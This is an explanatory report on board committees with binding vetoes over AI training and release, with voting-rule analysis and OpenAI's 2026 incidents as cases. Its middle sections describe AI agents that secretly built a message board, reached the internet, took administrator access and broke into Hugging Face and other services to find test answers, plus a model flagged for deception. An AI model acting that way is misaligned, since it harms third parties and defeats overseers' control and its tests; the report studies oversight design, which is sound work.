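# Board risk committees with a binding veto over AI training and deployment

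## What a safety veto is and how an AI model reaches release

A safety veto is the power to stop something a company's chief executive wants to do, on the ground that it is too dangerous. The holder may be a senior risk officer or a board committee, which is a group of directors given some of the full board's powers. At a company that develops advanced AI, the highest-stakes decisions are whether to train a model further and whether to release it. For both, it matters who can refuse when the chief executive wants to go ahead, and whether that refusal is binding.

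A company can hold a model back without anyone using a veto. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This decision would count as a veto only if the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to release the model and somebody else had prevented it. It is also unclear whether anyone used a veto when OpenAI paused training six weeks earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's long and fairly candid account of that pause, does not mention the board.

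### Who decides what in a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and the other officers run the business. The board has formal authority over nearly everything, but in practice it leaves most product launches to management and reserves matters such as large acquisitions and the choice of chief executive for itself. A safety veto gives directors, or someone who answers to them, the power to block one class of decisions that management would normally make.

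Most directors are part-time, so boards delegate detailed work, such as audit or executive pay, to committees. A committee acts for the board within limits set by the board or the company's founding documents, and the board can usually take back what it has delegated. A chief risk officer (CRO) is a full-time executive who runs the company's risk management and, in large banks, reports to both the board and the chief executive. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation sits above the business, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety, is a committee of the nonprofit's board.

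### Four grades of power

People use "veto" for powers that differ considerably in strength. A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to the model if whoever holds the power does nothing.

Giving advice is the weakest power a safety body can have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the test results for each major model and recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and may reject the group's recommendation or decide without its participation. The group therefore cannot block a release by doing nothing, which the framework calls a "filibuster". The chief executive or delegate also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms.

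A power to delay is stronger, though it can be hard to tell by how much. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". If the committee decides when the concerns are resolved, it effectively has a veto, because it can delay a release indefinitely, but if management decides, the committee can only delay the release for a while.

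A blocking veto lets a decision go ahead unless the veto holder acts to stop it. The Preparedness Framework gives OpenAI's board this kind of veto. The chief executive decides whether to go ahead, and the board may reverse that decision or order a different course. The procedure doesn't require the chief executive to wait for the board, so if the board learns of a release too late or cannot meet in time, the release goes ahead as if the board had approved it.

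Required approval reverses the default, so a decision may not go ahead until a named person or body approves it. A familiar example is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Under OpenAI's framework, a release needs approval only from the chief executive or the chief executive's delegate.

In this report, a refusal is binding if the person refused cannot lawfully proceed and cannot reverse the refusal alone. Advice does not meet the first condition, because the chief executive may lawfully ignore it. A risk officer's formal right to refuse does not meet the second if the chief executive can dismiss the officer at will, because the chief executive can then appoint a more agreeable replacement and ask again.

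A binding refusal need not be final. The full board may overrule its committee, and the chief executive may persuade it to do so, but the veto still serves its purpose because the chief executive needs other people's agreement. The word "lawfully" is the harder part of the definition, because the consequences of breaking a promise on a company's website may differ greatly from those of breaking an identically worded clause in its certificate of incorporation (the founding legal document, which ranks above bylaws and board resolutions).

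### From pretraining to general release

A veto also has to apply to a specific decision, and developing an AI model involves quite a few. The first large one is whether to start pretraining, in which developers compute the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, from an enormous body of text and other raw data. A language model is pretrained mostly by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. The company commits the computing power before anyone can test the finished model, but developers can save copies during training, known as checkpoints, and test those. OpenAI has promised to pick a checkpoint for review if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development.

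Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process shifts the parameters towards behaviour that scored well. Many of the tasks involve running code or using software tools, so a model in RL is already acting on real computers and can reach systems it should not if it is badly contained. For this reason, OpenAI put its frontier RL runs and internal use of its strongest models in its highest-risk class of work.

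In its August 2026 pause, OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It was alarmed by a cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have very dangerous hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by late September, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, and ideally for a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an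 aspiration because AI models are much less predictable than aircraft or nuclear plants.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. OpenAI's staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. For these tests, the staff use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

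Testers look at alignment as well as capability, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduces a pilot in which outside testers from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine models from inside the company.

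Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Staff may use it to write code or run experiments, sometimes as an agent that works through a long task with little supervision. A model can therefore do consequential work before the public has heard of it. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that OpenAI deploys only internally if they substantially extend the frontier of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It relies mainly on containment during research, and on alignment testing and close monitoring during internal deployment.

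External deployment often starts with a limited release to customers whom the developer has vetted or whose use it restricts. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes identity checks, rate limits and gradually expanding the group of users. The developer then makes a general release to anyone who signs up.

After release, a developer may still decide to add new features, let customers train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning), or publish the model's parameters. Once the parameters are published, others can keep copies that the developer cannot recall. Under the framework, such a change needs a new review if it means the existing safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

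### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The rules for each of these stages come mostly from safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards those capabilities trigger. Early UK government guidance said that companies should set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific measures at each, and be ready to pause development or deployment if the measures are not in place. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had introduced the concept in 2023, and developers began publishing frameworks that September.

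METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only six set both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA only for halting development, and Cohere sets neither.

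Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European rules,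 has a much lower bar that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

OpenAI's Astra model shows how a threshold works in practice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On that basis alone, OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already said that it sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when tests cannot rule that out. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

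Thresholds can therefore restrict development, but people have to decide how to apply them. The Preparedness Framework's instruction for a Critical cyber model is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's action in August was narrower, since Astra training that met the new security requirements continued. That may well be a fair reading of the framework, because the company had set stricter requirements by then and had not yet concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. People also have to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and two careful companies can reach different conclusions. The same month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

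At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes that decision, unless the board steps in. Changes to the Preparedness Framework follow the same process, in which the advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or delegate decides. The person the thresholds are supposed to restrain can therefore also change them, subject to the board.

### The case for a veto and the case against

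The argument for a veto is that people who gain from moving quickly should not be the only ones judging whether a model is dangerous. A chief executive deciding on a release faces pressure from investors and rivals to approve it, while most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company. Test results for new models are often ambiguous, and even someone acting in good faith is likely to read them favourably with a launch date to meet.

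The main objection is that part-time directors know less than the managers they would overrule, and much of what they do know comes from those managers. The SSC, for example, reviews decisions using reports it requires from the leadership that made them. Such a committee may approve something dangerous, or stall useful work by blocking something harmless because it cannot tell the difference. Delay is expensive even when management chooses it, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Critics can add that OpenAI held back twice in 2026 with no publicly known veto, although that is weak evidence about what would happen if the chief executive wanted to proceed.

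Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for any board. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, when the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Directors could approve such a rule in advance but could not apply it themselves, so a board's veto has to be used for larger, slower decisions.

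## Which decisions the veto should cover

A veto limited to releases would not have prevented OpenAI's worst known safety incident of 2026. In July, during internal tests, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible, so there was no release decision for a committee to veto.

The veto cannot cover every decision, because part-time directors cannot review every test and training job. Where it belongs depends mostly on how much anyone knows about the model at each step, what the company would lose by stopping, and whether the company can undo the step later.

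### From the first training run to later grants of access

When a company is about to start a large training run, the model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it. The evidence consists of forecasts, the behaviour of earlier models and the security of the training environment. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can forecast a model's strength from its pretraining loss, a measure that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. A veto at this point wastes no finished work, and the company can use its chips for something else. In an example from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing power to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. The bigger drawback is losing ground to rivals. Axios reported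 that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control, citing what might happen if one developer paused alone. The decision to start a run is easy to reverse, since the company can halt the run at any time.

Once a training run reaches a checkpoint, there is a model to test and a record of what it has done so far. In RL that record can be very informative, because it shows how the model behaved on real computers. Stopping at a checkpoint delays every later stage, but the developer loses little besides time because it can resume from the saved checkpoint. It can also return to an earlier checkpoint if training has made the model worse, though this doesn't undo anything the model did to other people's computers during training.

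Vetoing evaluations for dangerous capabilities is awkward because they produce the evidence for every later decision, including whether to release a model. But they are also among the riskiest things a developer does. Testers often switch off safeguards, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Delaying a test for a week to check the containment does little harm, while a break-in at another company can't be undone. The risk also extends to tests run by outside companies. Rep. Lieu's office (2026), in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, described how a Meta model still in development hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its setup.

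A developer has test results before it deploys a model internally, but these can miss a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests had not caught once a limited group of staff began using it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action and then restored limited access. Stopping at this stage slows the company's own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that the company took down a "well loved system" even though this somewhat reduced "internal acceleration". Cutting off access is quick, but staff may then have to check whatever the model has already changed.

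Companies can also keep models internal for months. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had internal models from August, September and November 2026 and had released none of them by 5 December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had made public. A committee that could veto only releases might have no say over any of the three while they remained internal.

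The most evidence is available at external release, when the developer has full test results and usually some experience of using the model internally. Stopping is expensive, because customers and investors may be expecting the product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between publishing a model's weights (the bulk of its parameters) and only allowing access through an API, a connection to a model that stays on the developer's computers. With an API, the developer can withdraw the model or tighten its safeguards, although it cannot reverse harm already done. Publishing the weights is irreversible, while a developer that waits another month loses a month of whatever it hoped to gain. A veto is therefore easier to justify for publishing weights than for any other decision on the list.

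Later, the company may give a model new tools, an internet connection or passwords to other systems. By then it has a record of how the model has been used, and it can usually revoke the access easily. A new connection can change a model's abilities more than another month of training can, even though granting it looks like too small a decision for a board. A model can also gain access that nobody decided to grant. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a research model that got onto the internet in September through a configuration error. A veto cannot prevent an error like that, but it can cover whether work restarts afterwards.

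### Compute, capability and activity as triggers

A company also needs a rule for which training runs, tests and releases are important enough for the veto to apply. The rule can depend on how much computing power a model used, what it can do, or what people are about to do with it.

Computing power is the easiest threshold to apply, because the company knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and the number is hard to dispute. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, the point at which California's SB 53 begins to treat a model as a frontier model. But in December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, as 机器之心 reported. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that McCandlish's figure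 includes reinforcement learning, so counting the later stages of training would not put those models over the threshold. A veto that began at 10^26 operations would therefore not have covered most of that year's Claude models.

The threshold might still have caught the most important models. McCandlish's statement covers only most Claude models, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that it is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute. A company could also lower the threshold to, say, 10^25. That would cover more of today's strong models, but also more harmless ones, and the company would have to lower it again as training methods improved.

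Compute seems more useful for deciding when to test. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power, so the schedule accounts for progress that a raw count misses.

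In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it reflects better methods as well as more chips. But it does not depend on RL at all, as Kaplan observes, so a committee relying on it alone would miss a model that became more dangerous during RL.

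Capability triggers are the most closely tied to danger, and they can work quickly. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had only a few days of test results on Astra when it concluded that the model might be Critical, and it announced restrictions the next day. But somebody has to build the model and run the dangerous test before the trigger can apply. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical, so a rule that halted development only at Critical would probably have let the work continue. The break-in happened during tests meant to measure cyber capabilities.

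An activity trigger depends on what staff are about to do, such as running a test with safeguards off or training a model that can use software tools, so nobody has to measure the model first. The hard part is drawing the boundaries between activities. Dean and Larsen, who want developers to log all their computing by type of work, need a whole supplement to separate research into new capabilities from other research. They concede that their basic scheme would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A board could use the first measure as a trigger, for example by requiring a review when AI's share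 of the research passes a set level. No developer is known to have tried this.

The triggers work better in combination. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began to require monitoring during RL and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule depends on both the activity and the model's capability, and for Astra-class models it covers every use with tools. A veto could have the same structure and use compute mainly to decide when the next round of testing is due.

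### The Hugging Face break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began RL runs on several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the most important of them Internal Model 1. During training, many copies of a model work on separate tasks as agents, and OpenAI had meant to keep most of these agents apart and offline. On 12 May, an agent left a note for others on an internal service for downloading software, and the agents gradually turned the service into a message board. On 26 May, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who had to deal with the consequences in July did not learn of its significance at the time.

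By 26 June, agents had administrator access to the download service. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, describes the next missed warning, on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Security staff opened an incident the next day, blocked one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

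Over the next few days, agents that were stuck on test questions searched other companies' systems for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune, four other services. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, staff linked it to the attack the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

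OpenAI's analysis suggests that the break-in was preventable. On many training runs, the company already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not use them on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This may overstate what monitoring would have caught at the time, since OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. In a separate test after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. The evaluation also had a flaw that someone could have spotted in advance. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

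### The pauses from August to October

Right after the incident, OpenAI quarantined Internal Model 1 and stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. It then paused RL for two weeks, a pause it announced on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how well its models behaved. Not For Private Gain says the largest run restarted on 28 August.

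Four weeks later, on 25 September, OpenAI paused again, suspending all training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). Reuters traced this pause to the configuration error that had let a research model onto the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, added that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of earlier incidents on federal government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

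OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. Le Recul reported that on 29 September, during the training pause, OpenAI released a new model that it had rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company had evidently judged that this model was fit to release while conditions for training others were not yet safe enough. A committee that could veto only training or only release would have had no say over the other decision.

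### Which vetoes would have caught it

Even if a committee had refused every product OpenAI proposed that summer, the agents would still have reached Hugging Face. Some of OpenAI's own rules have a similar gap. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the company's Frontier Governance Framework, which is backed by legal penalties, applies mainly to models OpenAI deploys externally.

A veto over starting the training run would probably not have helped either. Internal Model 1 was not a large jump in scale, and OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that the agents later escaped from. A veto at a checkpoint during training would have had a better chance. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that probing of the surrounding systems and serious forms of forbidden communication had increased as training went on. A reviewer who saw that trend in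 June would have had good reason to stop the run, but OpenAI only put the evidence together afterwards.

The evaluation was the best place to intervene. Before it began, a reviewer could have asked why the usual monitors were off and what the agents were meant to do when a task proved impossible. The reviewer could have approved the test on the condition that monitoring was in place first. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The restart on 7 July was an even clearer opportunity to intervene, because the agents had just crashed an internal service.

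A veto over internal deployment might not have covered any of this, depending on whether the company counted testing as deployment. A veto over access could in theory have covered the download service's link to the internet, but directors probably wouldn't have reviewed a tool for installing software packages.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the message board, so even a committee with a veto over the restart would quite possibly have approved it if it relied on their briefing. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the SSC played any role beforehand, or even heard about the earlier containment failures. A veto over restarts is useful only if the committee has the record of the whole run as well as an account of the latest problem.

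### Keeping the committee's list short

One objection is that reviewing all this would swamp the committee. The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff for oversight. If they had to rule on every checkpoint and evaluation, they would either delay a lot of harmless work or start approving things they had not read. Approving things unread is arguably worse than having no veto, because management could cite the committee's approval if something went wrong.

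I think of the answer as a division of labour.

 The committee keeps the decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, and delegates the rest under rules that it sets in advance.

| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Board committee | Starting the company's largest training runs; the first internal deployment and first external release of a model clearly stronger than its predecessors; publishing such a model's weights; restarting work after a serious escape from containment |
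| Risk officer or safety panel, reporting to the committee | Continuing past planned checkpoints; running tests with safeguards off; giving frontier models new tools, passwords or internet access |
| On-call staff, under standing rules | Pausing any run or test after a serious alert |

The committee's share of decisions would be manageable. A developer that started three of these runs a year and released a stronger model every two months would send it about fifteen decisions a year, plus any restarts. For a large training run, the committee could ask for a safety case or something similar.

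The middle row is the weak point, because a design like this would delegate the handling of most of the warnings that were missed at OpenAI. The responders who decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue presumably thought the problem was minor. A rule telling staff to escalate "serious" problems would not have helped, because it relies on the same judgement that failed. A safer rule would tie escalation to facts that staff can check, such as whether a model has reached a system that was off limits to it.

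That rule could send the committee more cases than it can handle. Reuters reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As a compromise, the risk officer could clear a first breach once staff have contained it, and any second breach in the same run or evaluation would go to the committee. At OpenAI, agents reached the internet on 26 May and gained administrator access to the download service on 26 June. If staff had recorded both as breaches in the same run, the committee would have received the case about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

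Restarting should also require more authority than stopping. A fairly junior engineer should be able to order a pause without asking anyone, because a mistaken pause usually causes some delay. Someone more senior who was not responsible for the original work should decide whether to restart, because a mistaken restart can let the same failure happen again, as it did in July. OpenAI said in August that it was writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

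## Required approval compared with a power to block

For each decision on the committee's list, the company also needs a rule for what happens if the committee fails to decide. Required approval and a blocking veto differ little in practice if every director attends and votes yes or no. On a committee of three, a rule that requires two votes to approve a release lets through the same models as a rule that requires two votes to block one. The results differ when a director is absent or undecided, or when a test result has not arrived. In those cases, the release goes ahead under a blocking veto but waits under required approval.

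OpenAI's board has had its power to block since the company's first framework, in December 2023, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. The advisory group was to send its recommendations to both Altman and the board, which would give directors some warning of a release.

### Absence, silence and deadlines

A quorum is the number of members who must attend for a committee's vote to count. Suppose a committee of five has a quorum of three, and three members are unreachable in the week of a launch. The other two cannot hold a valid vote, so a committee with a blocking veto cannot stop the launch that week, while required approval holds the model back until someone returns. Members can also stay away on purpose, either to defeat a blocking veto if they side with management or to stall a release they oppose if approval is required. A company with a blocking veto should therefore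 set a low quorum, and perhaps let a single director order a short stop until the others can meet.

Abstentions work similarly. Suppose all five directors attend, and two vote for a motion, one votes against and two abstain. If the rules require a majority of those present, the motion fails because it needed three votes. Under required approval, the motion was to approve the release, so the release does not go ahead. Under a blocking veto, the motion was to stop the release, so the two abstentions allow it to go ahead.

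Management will reasonably want a deadline, because a committee could otherwise stop a product by ignoring the request. But if an unanswered request counts as approved after 14 days, the committee has only a power to block, which expires after 14 days. A better rule would send the request to the full board when the deadline passes and keep the model unreleased in the meantime. The clock should start only when the committee agrees that it has the complete file. Otherwise, management could use up most of the time by sending unfavorable results late.

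Committees will often want to attach conditions to an approval, such as having monitors running before a test begins. The company then has to decide who confirms that the condition is met. If management does, the chief executive effectively regains control of that part of the decision. The approval should also lapse if the condition later fails, for instance if a monitor breaks down during the test.

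A chief executive who loses in the committee may appeal to the full board. If release requires the committee's approval, the model stays unreleased during the appeal without any special rule. If the committee has only a power to block, the company needs a written rule that the block stands until the board has ruled, because otherwise management could release the model before the board meets. Appeals also tend to favour release, since management has little reason to appeal an approval. Letting an outvoted director or the head of safety appeal would partly correct this.

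### Who has to prove what

Under a blocking veto, directors who want to stop a release have to make the case that it is dangerous, mostly from information that management gives them. Required approval usually puts the burden on management. *Safety cases for frontier AI* likewise argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, add that a safety case covers deployment only "in a given context". A convincing argument to a committee for release to a hundred vetted customers may therefore be a poor one for release to everybody.

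Requiring a committee's approval doesn't automatically put the burden of proof on the people seeking it. The committee could fall into the habit of approving anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The company therefore needs to write down the standard of proof as well as the voting rule.

At least twice in 2026, OpenAI treated insufficient evidence of safety as a reason to hold back. It restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and in September it kept training paused until it was confident in its new safeguards. As far as outsiders know, management judged the evidence both times. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that after the August pause, some people online asked what evidence would let outsiders check that the company had met its own requirements.

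Neither required approval nor a power to block helps much when nobody knows that evidence is missing. The long-running model that OpenAI had to withdraw from its staff failed in ways that the existing tests did not cover. A committee reviewing those tests beforehand would have thought the evidence was complete and probably approved the model.

Westover (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, an honest committee would have to refuse every such model. Westover expects approval instead, because the pressure to continue is large and the arguments will be complicated enough to support almost any conclusion, so companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

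Westover is criticising a scheme in which outside auditors judge the safety case, but his objection seems at least as serious for part-time directors, who are closer to the company and usually know less about the technology. The objection doesn't favour a blocking veto, though, because the company would then release the same model without anyone having to make a case for it. Westover prefers simple limits that need no judgement about a particular model, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research until it is six months old.

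### How much risk is too much

An expected-value calculation gives a rough definition of "safe enough". Let B be the gain from releasing a model now instead of waiting, L the loss if the release causes serious harm, and p the probability of that harm. The expected value of releasing is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). If B = 1 and L = 99, the company should release only if the probability of serious harm is below 1%.

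B is easy to overestimate because it covers only what the company and its users would lose by waiting. OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to 刘, so a model that added a tenth to that would bring in about $220 million a month. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. If L is $200 billion, the company should refuse to release a month early when the probability of severe harm is above about 0.11%, or one in 900. Revenue is a crude measure because it ignores costs and the value to users, but even if the true gain were ten times larger, the limit would be only about 1.1%.

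The limit also depends on whose losses count. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own L falls from 99 to 9.9, and its limit rises from 1% to about 9%. A chief executive who honestly estimated the risk at 5% would then have a commercial reason to release the model, even though the risk was five times what the public should accept.

No committee can measure such a risk to a fraction of a percent. Suppose its members think the probability of harm is equally likely to be 0.2% or 5%. The average is 2.6%, so with a limit of 1% they should hold the model back, even though there is an even chance that the risk is well below the limit. When the limit is this low, uncertainty mostly counts against release, because the true risk can be far above the limit but only slightly below it. This asymmetry is a good argument for required approval when the possible harm is enormous. For a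 new feature that the company can withdraw in an hour, L might be no larger than B, so the limit would be 50% and a blocking veto would probably be enough.

Westover wants AI development to slow down but accepts that pausing for too long could let an adversary build powerful AI first. Anyone who takes this seriously should add it to B, so people who disagree about the risk from rivals will get very different limits from the same formula. But if another month of testing might change the decision, the committee should subtract the value of that information from B.

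### Adding reviewers

A company can also reduce the risk by having several people check each AI model. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modelled organisations whose members screen projects and sometimes reject good ones or accept bad ones. They compared two extreme designs: a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval from each reviewer in turn, and a polyarchy, in which any reviewer can accept it alone. If each of two reviewers passes a project with probability q, and they err independently, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − q)², so the polyarchy accepts more projects.

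Kretschmer and Jaspersen (2020) point out in *The Efficiency of Mediocrity* that the 1986 analysis covers only two reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended the approach to committees in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* and asked how many members should have to agree. Suppose an AI developer has three independent reviewers, each of whom passes a safe model with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2.

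| Rule | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 90% | 20% |
| All three must agree | 73% | 0.8% |
| Two of the three must agree | 97% | 10% |
| Any one of the three is enough | 99.9% | 49% |

Majority rule stops more unsafe models than a single reviewer does, and it approves more safe ones. Unanimity stops nearly every unsafe model but also more than a quarter of the safe ones, so the choice between majority rule and unanimity depends on how common unsafe models are. If 5% of proposed models are unsafe, a model that passes by two votes to one has a 2% chance of being unsafe, compared with about 0.06% for one that passes unanimously. A company that accepts a risk of at most 1% should then require unanimity. If only 1% of proposed models are unsafe, the risk after a two-to-one vote is 0.4%, which is within that limit, so majority rule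 is better.

With the same numbers, the default makes a large difference when one of the three reviewers is absent. If approving a release still takes two votes, both remaining reviewers must agree, as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, and 4% of unsafe models pass. If blocking a release takes two votes, either reviewer can let the model through, as in their polyarchy, and 36% pass. Required approval also lets fewer safe models through, 81% compared with 99% under the blocking veto.

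In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that four groups should all have to approve a potentially risky deployment, or continued development past a checkpoint. Each would also have a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. He thinks this would have prevented the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, because the engineers could only advise against launching, not veto it. With the pass rates above, four independent reviewers would let through 0.16% of unsafe models but only 66% of safe ones. To address the blocking of safe models, Mowshowitz says people should be able to disagree with a decision without vetoing it.

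These benefits depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three read the same evidence and make the same errors, they always vote the same way, and every rule in the table passes 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. Even if they share a single judgement in only one case out of ten and judge independently in the rest, unanimity passes 2.7% of unsafe models, more than three times as many as when they always judge independently.

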